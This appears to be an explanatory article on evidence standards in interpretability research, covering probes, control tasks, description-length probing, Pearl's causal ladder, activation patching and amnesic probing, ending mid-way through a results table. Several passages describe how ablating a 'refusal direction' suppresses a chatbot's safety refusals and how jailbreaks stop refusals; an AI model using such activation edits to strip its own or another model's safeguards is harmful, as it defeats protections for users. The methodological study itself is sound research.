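# Standards of Evidence for Interpretability Claims: Probes, Circuits and Causal Tests

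## Interpretability claims and the kinds of evidence behind them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally and how those computations produce their behaviour. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, on which the behaviour depends. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore record or alter the numbers inside a working model to draw conclusions, such as that a layer represents whether a sentence is true or that a particular direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. Many hope to use such findings to catch dangerous behaviour that external testing would miss. However, the findings differ considerably in strength, and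 a measurement that fully supports one claim may give almost no support to another that sounds similar.

### What there is to measure

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with every input. Researchers usually treat the activations at one layer and one token position as a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

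The most important of these vectors is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which carry information between token positions. Each head assigns weights to the tokens and adds to the current position a transformed mixture of the information at the positions with large weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. MLPs often seem to be where a model retrieves facts. Since every head and MLP only adds to the stream, its value at any layer is the original encoding plus the sum of all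 contributions so far. An experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

### Two research programmes

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches that work in opposite directions. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, they break the network into components and try to work out what each one does. Circuit research, the form of reverse engineering that matters most here, is the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour.

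The basic tool of the concept-based programme is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. To probe for refusal, a researcher collects activations at one layer from prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, then fits a classifier (often logistic regression) to separate the two groups. If the classifier also succeeds on prompts outside its training set, refusal is decodable from that layer.

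Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to find a direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They averaged the residual stream separately over 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to unit length to get a refusal direction $r$. Steering adds this direction to an activation $x$, giving $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $r$, giving $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$.

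Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. An SAE is a separate model that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the few directions whose numbers are not zero. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature. Researchers label a feature by examining when it switches on. Joad and colleagues, for instance, ranked features by how much more often they fired on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, but many published "features" have only a label and a firing pattern.

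Circuit researchers begin with a set of prompts that exercise some behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections, which they claim carries the behaviour out. To find one they intervene. Ablation, in the general sense, replaces a component's activation with something uninformative, such as zero or the component's average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation that the same component produced on a different input. For refusal, one would run the model on a request for help with a burglary and on a similar but harmless request, storing the activations from both. One would then rerun the burglary prompt, substitute the harmless activation at one attention head, and see whether the model still refuses. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $S$ as

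$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $\tilde h_S$ the substituted activation, and $M$ a score such as the model's preference for the first word of a refusal. Automated methods repeat this across the whole network. One of them, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the output, patches the connections one at a time and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. What survives is the proposed circuit, to which researchers usually attach a faithfulness score, a measure of how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own.

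### Four claims about refusal

Suppose that a researcher has found a promising vector in the middle layers of a chatbot and wants to report what it has to do with refusing harmful requests. There are at least four things the report might assert:

- Refusal can be decoded here.
- Changing this activation changes refusal.
- The model normally uses this activation to decide whether to refuse.
- This is the mechanism of refusal, and the only one.

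The decodability claim is about a classifier and the information available to it, so it would hold even if no later layer used that information. To show control, the researcher has to edit the activation and observe the output. The standard example is now the 2024 work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues. As Joad and colleagues summarise it, removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and amplifying the direction produced refusals of harmless ones.

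Showing that an activation can control a behavior does not show that the model normally uses it to produce that behavior. A passenger can stop a car by pulling the handbrake, but that is no evidence that the driver ordinarily stops it that way. Similarly, a strong push along some direction could force a refusal even if the model's refusals on everyday prompts depend on something else. A claim about normal use concerns the values the activation takes without intervention and how those values affect the output. A claim to have found the mechanism is stronger still, since it implies that the account is complete and that there are no competing explanations.

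### Necessity and sufficiency

Two terms from causal reasoning, necessity and sufficiency, help to sort the experiments. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Experimenters test for necessity by ablating the component. To test for sufficiency, they run the model on an input without the relevant information, copy in the component's activation from a run that has it, and check whether the behaviour appears. For a whole circuit, they instead keep the circuit's activations from the informative run, replace all activations outside it with those from the uninformative run, and check whether the behaviour survives.

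Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If two groups of attention heads can each trigger a refusal, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the model still refuses when one is removed. Deleting the encoding of the input tokens would stop refusals along with everything else the model does, so the encoding is necessary for refusal but explains nothing about it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommended in 2024 patching in both directions, by restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in an intact one.

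"Sufficient" also has a weaker sense. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They call components sufficient if altering them is enough to shift the model's output on average, even if those components could not produce the behaviour alone. Their standard for necessity, however, is stricter than the one in Barez and colleagues' survey. They call a component necessary for a particular input if the output would have been different without it, and they hold that an average effect of ablation does not establish this.

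### Pearl's three rungs

That stricter standard is based on a hierarchy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped found the modern theory of causal inference. The hierarchy ranks questions by the kind of evidence they need. Questions of association are about whether two things occur together, and questions of intervention are about whether changing one changes the other. Counterfactual questions are about whether changing one would have changed the other in a single case that has already happened. Joshi and colleagues apply all three kinds of question to refusal.

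At the level of association, the researcher observes the model without intervening on it. Let $y$ record whether the model refuses and let $h$ be the activation at a given layer. The finding is that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, meaning that knowing the activation improves one's prediction of refusal. The researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

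In an intervention, the experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value, written $do(h := \tilde h)$ in Pearl's notation, and leaves the rest of the computation in place. The experimenter then compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. If they differ, intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues draw no further conclusion. The result does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

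After a jailbreak has led a model to give harmful help, a researcher can ask the counterfactual question of what change to the activation would have made the model refuse that same prompt. In Pearl's three-step method, the researcher infers the background conditions that produced the observed run, changes the variable of interest, and works out the new result with those conditions held fixed. Although counterfactuals are the highest rung of Pearl's ladder, a sound answer covers only this one pass through the network and may not hold for other prompts.

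In a neural network the counterfactual rung can look easy to reach. No doctor can give the same patient the drug and withhold it, but anyone with access to a model can rerun the same prompt with one activation overwritten. Joshi and colleagues reply that patching carries out only the middle step of the recipe and lacks a model of what should stay fixed. The reply seems to me-

rit some weight. A rerun settles what happens when one overwrites a particular vector. It settles what would have happened had the model not registered the request as harmful only if the vector holds that information and nothing else, which the rerun cannot show. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide.

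### Why evidence from one rung does not reach the next

Association does not establish an intervention effect, because an activation and a behavior can be correlated through a common cause. For example, an early layer might detect violent vocabulary and pass that signal to the output by one route while also influencing the activation under study. A probe on that activation would predict refusals very well, but overwriting it would change nothing. More data of the same kind would not help, because a model in which the activation causes refusal and a model in which it is a by-product can produce identical observations, so distinguishing them requires editing the activation.

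An intervention's average effect across prompts does not establish a counterfactual claim about any one of them. An edit that raises the refusal rate over 200 prompts may still fail to stop the one jailbreak under investigation. Joshi and colleagues use the term "rung mismatch" for claims whose wording implies a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method reached, and they found the problem common enough in published papers to audit.

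Evidence of the right kind can still be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, in which the available tests narrow the possibilities to a class of hypotheses that all predict the same results on those tests. They compare it to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up won't distinguish them, but a magnet will.

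Joad and colleagues computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. Successful steering along one direction therefore cannot show that it is the refusal direction, since steering along the others also works.

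Joad and colleagues learned more from ablation. Removing the direction derived from safety prompts nearly abolished safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal broadly. A single direction can therefore be effective for controlling refusal even when the underlying structure has several parts. Joad and colleagues say that they did not set out to establish causal mediation.

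Combining different kinds of evidence does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines a cue that demonstrably changed models' decisions. Its analysis of three models located structure related to the cue, recovered it from the activations and changed the models' explanations by patching, but no effect specific to the cue survived the controls. Each positive result had another explanation that did not involve the cue. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that even if an attention head matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and has a reversible ablation effect, a label for its role is not justified without matched interventional tests.

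Distinguishing between rival explanations requires a case where they predict different results. For example, a direction that appears to track refusal might instead track whether the model has recognised a request as harmful, since the two nearly always coincide on ordinary prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different token positions, and showed by intervention that they are separable. According to that summary, under some successful jailbreaks the model stopped refusing while its activations still marked the request as harmful.

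## What probe accuracy shows, and what control tasks correct

Researchers who claim that a layer encodes a property usually report how accurately a probe predicts the property from that layer's activations. But they train the probe on thousands of labelled examples, and some of its accuracy may come from those labels instead of the model. Computational linguists encountered this problem early because they had large collections of text with the grammar marked by hand and wanted to know how much of that grammar language models had learned. They proposed the main remedies in 2019 and 2020, for models far smaller than today's.

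### How a probe gets its accuracy

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They ran 39,832 sentences of hand-annotated English through the model and recorded each word's vector at the first layer above the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the model uses context. The probe had to predict each word's part-of-speech tag from its vector, choosing from 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

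Their simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector for one word. The matrix $A$ and the offsets $b$ turn $h$ into 45 scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct tags get high probabilities. A more powerful probe puts a hidden layer in between, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the probe a small MLP, in this case with 1,000 hidden units, and it can combine the entries of $h$ in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

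On sentences outside the training set, the linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the tags right. A probe could score highly even if ELMo did not represent parts of speech, because most English words nearly always take the same tag. If the vector identifies the word, the probe can learn that word's usual tag from the training labels ("the" is a determiner, "of" is a preposition). ELMo would then have contributed little beyond preserving the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if the vectors lose nothing about the sentence, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

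A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang also passed ELMo's word embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe on its output was still 96.3 per cent accurate, less than one percentage point below the accuracy on the trained model. Researchers have since applied the same kind of baseline to SAE features.

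### Random labels for every word

A control task measures how well a probe could do by memorising one label for each word. To build one for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang give each word type $v$ (a distinct word in the vocabulary) a random tag $C(v)$, drawn with the same frequencies that the tags have in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, whatever the sentence, so the labels for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are $C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)$. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a preposition and "ran" a determiner. Hewitt and Liang then train a new probe of the same design on the same vectors with these labels.

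English grammar does not predict these labels. To get one right, the probe has to identify the word and reproduce the label it learned for that word in training. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the others.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of its twin on the control task. Hewitt and Liang obtained these figures, in per cent, for ELMo's first layer with default settings:

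| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

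The linear probe and the MLPs are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLPs can also memorise an arbitrary assignment of tags to words with more than 92 per cent accuracy. An MLP's score of 97.3 is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have scored nearly as high on meaningless tags. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal of the arbitrary assignment.

The probe trained on the control task and the probe trained on real tags are separate classifiers with separate weights. The control result therefore shows that a probe of this design can memorise, but not whether the one trained on real tags did. For this reason, selectivity does not divide the score into 71.2 points due to memorisation and 26.0 due to grammar.

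In the second task, the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe scores pairs of words by multiplying their vectors through a single matrix. In discussing the default settings, they give its selectivity as 16.7, but their table has that figure only for a probe trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The default figure is 6.6, so the bilinear probe still has an advantage over the MLPs, but a much smaller one than the discussion suggests.

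Dropout was the usual way to regularize probes, but it generally failed to make the MLPs more selective. For the MLP with two hidden layers, dropout lowered selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer worked better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags, while its control accuracy dropped to 80.6 per cent.

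The probes also made different mistakes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had marked it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name. If so, the probe partly computed the distinction itself.

### A reversed ranking of layers

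Several earlier studies had found that probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers were better at identifying parts of speech than probes on the second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, with a linear probe scoring 97.2 per cent on the first layer and 96.6 per cent on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word embeddings, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a shortcut to the tag.

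Selectivity also changed the comparison with the untrained network. The second layer's accuracy is barely higher (96.6 against 96.3), which alone is little evidence that the layer learned anything about parts of speech. But the untrained network's selectivity is only 20.6, so probes on it seem to rely far more on word identity than probes on the second layer do.

The reversal comes almost entirely from the control task. Real accuracy differs by only 0.6 points between the layers, while control accuracy is 6 points lower on the second layer (65.2 against 71.2). This is good evidence that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, but it is not direct evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open. They describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across probes, but in their table the bilinear probe for dependency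 edges is slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

### Whether reading differs from learning

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that one should hold a probe back. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a tag $T$ and an activation vector $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

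Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term exactly. But a probe's average loss on the true tags, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller than it, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so using a deliberately weak one only makes the estimate worse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode the structure or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict tags from the vectors only if the vectors carry information about the tags.

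Pimentel and colleagues also objected to penalising memorisation. Knowing a language involves remembering many individual words, and the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. They also drew the opposite lesson from the "Systems" errors, arguing that more complex probes should misrepresent the model less often because they are more accurate overall. Here that argument rests on a difference of 0.1 points between the linear probe and the MLP.

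Their next result undermines probing more generally. A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less if different sentences always produce different vectors, which is nearly certain with real-valued numbers, because one could then in principle recover the whole sentence from its vector. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its parts of speech, which is a property of English and would be the same for any model that gives different sentences different vectors.

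Pimentel and colleagues tested how much information BERT, an early transformer from Google, adds to a simple baseline. They replaced BERT's vector for each word with one that ignores context, rather than randomising labels, and measured how much information was lost. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT scored higher than fastText, a standard set of context-free word vectors, in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations it scored higher in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent. In Turkish, BERT's part-of-speech estimate was 4.2 per cent below that of fastText. In theory this cannot happen, since discarding context never adds information. They attribute it to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data.

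That explanation brings the probe back into the argument. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends the distinction between rich activations and a probe that learns the task, provided that "or" allows both to be true at once. It also examines the error in the estimated advantage over the baseline. Write $p$ and $p_c$ for the true distributions of tags given the original and the context-free vectors, and $q$ and $q_c$ for the probes' approximations to them. The error is then

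$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c),$$

where KL measures how far an approximation is from the truth. As *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* points out, the error is small when the probes fit both cases about equally well. A researcher who compares estimates without checking this may be comparing the probes.

Pimentel and colleagues are right about information, and their theorem creates a problem for interpretability. If "decodable" means decodable by a probe of any size, almost every property that a reader could determine from the input is decodable from almost every layer, so finding one is barely informative. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original but is useless to a recipient without the key. The later layers of a network are in a similar position because they have only a fixed amount of computation for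 extracting information from the output of earlier layers. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what those layers could extract. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so a linear probe is a reasonable, if rough, stand-in for them. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth studying, but they considered it hard to define and did not attempt it.

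### Counting the effort

At almost the same time, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the activations, Alice can send the rule and a few corrections, which takes few bits. If the labels are arbitrary, she has to send nearly the full list.

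In the version that is easiest to run, called online coding, Alice sends the tags in blocks. Bob has no probe yet, so the first $t_1$ tags cost $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

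$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the tags, $S$ for the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ for the probe after block $i$. A probe that needs only a few examples soon makes good predictions and keeps the total low. One that gets there only after seeing most of the data has already run up a large bill, even if its final accuracy is just as high. Variational coding, the other version, charges directly for the size of the probe.

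Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with description length on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and control task and an MLP with two hidden layers. On the plain word embeddings, the probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on random tags and 93.7 per cent on real ones, so selectivity was negative. Yet online coding took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. When they varied the design of the probe at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10. Variational coding also pruned unneeded units during training, reducing the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75 for real tags and between 137 and 481 for random ones.

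Description length is also less sensitive to the random seed than accuracy is. On the real task, the first contextual layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48). The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

Description length favours the first layer, whose real tags took 96 kilobits to encode, compared with 115 for the second. It therefore agrees with raw accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's comparison and disagrees with selectivity. Random tags took 515 kilobits on the first layer and 717 on the second, and subtracting the real from the random gives 419 and 602, which puts the second layer ahead again. Both pairs of researchers found that the first layer makes tags slightly easier to read and word identity much easier. Their rankings differ because they disagree over whether a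 layer should get credit for making memorisation hard. A researcher who wants to know how accessible the tags are should not give that credit, but one who suspects that a probe is exploiting word identity has reason to look at the control.

### A probe that defied the control

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that does not fit this assumption. Instead of training a classifier on top of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they had GPT-2 answer questions about grammar. They gave it a sentence followed by one of its words and read the word's tag from the model's prediction of the next token. They trained a prefix equivalent to 200 tokens of input to tell the model what to do, and left GPT-2's own weights unchanged.

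This prompting probe got 94.28 per cent of real tags right and 74.48 per cent of random ones, for a selectivity of 19.80. It was less selective than a conventional MLP (24.43) or logistic regression (40.81), and so apparently the most capable of learning the task for itself. But when Li and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random numbers, the prompting probe learned almost nothing. Its accuracy on real tags fell to 13.14 per cent, barely above the 12.58 per cent from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.89 per cent.

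Its accuracy on the *random* tags also fell, from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent. GPT-2 cannot have stored the random dictionary, which was drawn up after the model was trained. The trained model presumably supplied a way to tell words apart and attach responses to them, which the prefix could exploit because it acts from inside the model's computation. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's account of the two ELMo layers implies the same, since they used the same probe on both and explained the different control scores by how easily words can be identified from each layer. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations, because a difference across layers or models may come from the probe or the activations.

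### Information the model did not need

All of these methods test whether information is present and accessible in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a model's task requires that information. They trained models on natural language inference, where the task is to determine whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had probed such models for the tense of the main verb. A high score on that probe might suggest that the model uses tense when it compares the sentences.

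To test this reading, they changed the models' training data. They started with a standard collection of 392,702 pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense no longer varied, it could not help a model tell one answer from another. They did the same for singular subjects and for singular objects. For comparison, they also trained models on random samples of the full collection, matched in size to the filtered sets.

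They then probed the resulting sentence vectors for the property that had never varied in training. The probes were right 72 to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. For tense, probe accuracy on one recurrent model was 82.79 per cent when the model had trained on past-tense pairs and 82.93 per cent when it had trained on ordinary pairs. Across all models and properties, holding the property fixed never lowered probe accuracy by as much as three points.

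Ravichander and colleagues filtered the sentences with an automatic parser whose labels matched those of an established benchmark only about 88 or 89 per cent of the time, so some sentences with the wrong tense or number probably got in. These sentences are unlikely to explain why the scores barely moved. Memorisation by the probe, which control tasks are designed to expose, does not explain it either, because the words that gave away the answer in the probe's training data did not recur in its test data.

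Much of the information came from the GloVe embeddings that the models started with. Other researchers had trained these embeddings on large amounts of text, and the vector for "walked" may already differ from the one for "walks" in a regular way. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full collection, the same recurrent model's tense score fell from 82.48 to 61.4 per cent. A study that probes a model with borrowed embeddings is therefore probing the results of two training tasks at once, and may attribute to the second what the model got from the first. But the embeddings do not account for all of the probes' accuracy, because with random embeddings and a fixed property together, probes still scored between 61 and 71 per cent, about the same as when the property varied.

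A smaller experiment replaced natural language with pairs of strings made from the letters a, b and c. The first string "implied" the second if both began with the same letter. In one version, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. The presence of a c was unrelated to the right answer and to everything else in the data, yet probes could detect it from the trained model's vectors well above chance. Adding units to the probe did not reliably raise its score, but using a model with fewer units lowered the score, while performance on the main task held steady. It seems that a network with spare capacity retains irrelevant details of its input, perhaps because nothing in training removes them.

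A control task would not have detected the problem here. It tests whether the probe could have reached its score by memorising, and a probe can pass that test using information the model ignores. Random relabelling cannot show whether the model uses the information, because the probe and its control both only read the activations. Ravichander and colleagues suggest suppressing the property and checking whether performance drops, an idea close to amnesic probing. They add that the result is clearest when performance does not drop, since the model then evidently did not need the property.

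### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers still use selectivity, though they have had to adapt it to questions other than grammar. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how decodable 12 linguistic properties were at 19 checkpoints in the training of two small open models. Some of their probes predicted how frequent a pair or triple of tokens is in ordinary text. A probe could do this by memorising the pairs or triples, so the control task gives each one its own random value.

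In other settings, a probe's most likely shortcut is something other than the words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step. They took the activation at each token of the reasoning and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the activation, on 25 tasks ranging from arithmetic to film recommendations. They put all the activations from one question into either the training set or the test set, so no probe could benefit from having seen other parts of the same chain.

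The probes' score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. But patches from early in the reasoning work more often than patches from later on. A probe could therefore score well by detecting roughly how far along the chain an activation came from and predicting the success rate at that point.

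Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to deal with this. The first adapts Hewitt and Liang's design, using positions in place of words. Every activation at the fortieth token, for example, gets the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. These probes averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen, so probes can read position from the activations to some extent.

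For the second control, they kept the real labels but shuffled them among activations at the same position. If 30 per cent of patches at the fortieth token worked before the shuffle, 30 per cent are still labelled as working afterwards, but which ones is random. A probe trained on these labels can learn only the success rate at each position. It reached 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, far short of the real probes. This control is more informative than the first because it directly tests the rival explanation, that the real probes' scores came from the success rate at each position.

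Some results are weaker than the averages suggest. On a set of questions about causal judgement, Qwen's probe scored 0.52, which is 0.04 above the shuffled control and slightly below the control with random labels for positions. Shuffling also removes more than one association at once. Some questions may be easier to rescue than others wherever the patch comes from, and some activations may come from tokens where the model is just writing down the answer. A probe that picked up either of these would beat the shuffled control as easily as one that detected something about the state of the reasoning.

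## Removing a property to test whether the model uses it

A model that relies on a property should do worse at its task once that property is gone from its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to test BERT, which was trained to fill in words missing from a sentence. Earlier probes had decoded parts of speech and sentence structure from BERT's activations with high accuracy. To find out whether BERT uses that information to predict words, Elazar and colleagues erased one property at a time, passed the edited activations through the rest of the model, and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

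### Erasing by repeated projection

To erase a property they used iterative null-space projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) had introduced for removing protected attributes such as gender. It begins with a linear probe. If the property has two values, the probe's answer depends on the activation $h$ only through $w^\top h$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. INLP projects the activation onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which that product is zero:

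$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

This is the directional ablation that Joad and colleagues applied to refusal, except that the direction comes from a classifier. For a property with more than two values, the probe has a weight matrix $W$ with one row per value, and the projection is $P = I - W^{+}W$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$.

After one projection, the original probe gives the same answer for every input, but a new probe can often still predict the property, because other directions may also carry some of the information. INLP therefore trains another probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Their labels for grammatical relations had 41 values, and each round removed one direction per value,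 so 18 rounds removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions.

Deleting many directions from an activation is likely to hurt the model, whatever those directions encode. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed randomly chosen directions, equal in number to those they had erased to remove the property. They counted the erased directions as important for word prediction only if erasing them did more damage than random removal. Otherwise, they found no evidence that the model uses the property.

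In another control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property by appending a short vector encoding its correct value to each activation, then retraining the output layer. If word accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. Otherwise, the projection must have removed something else as well. They call this control "selectivity", though Hewitt and Liang had used that word for a comparison with random labels.

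### What BERT lost

In the main experiment BERT could see the word that it had to predict, and the erasure came after the last layer. The task was therefore close to copying, and BERT got about 94 per cent of words right before any edit. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Words right, property removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property handed back |
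|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

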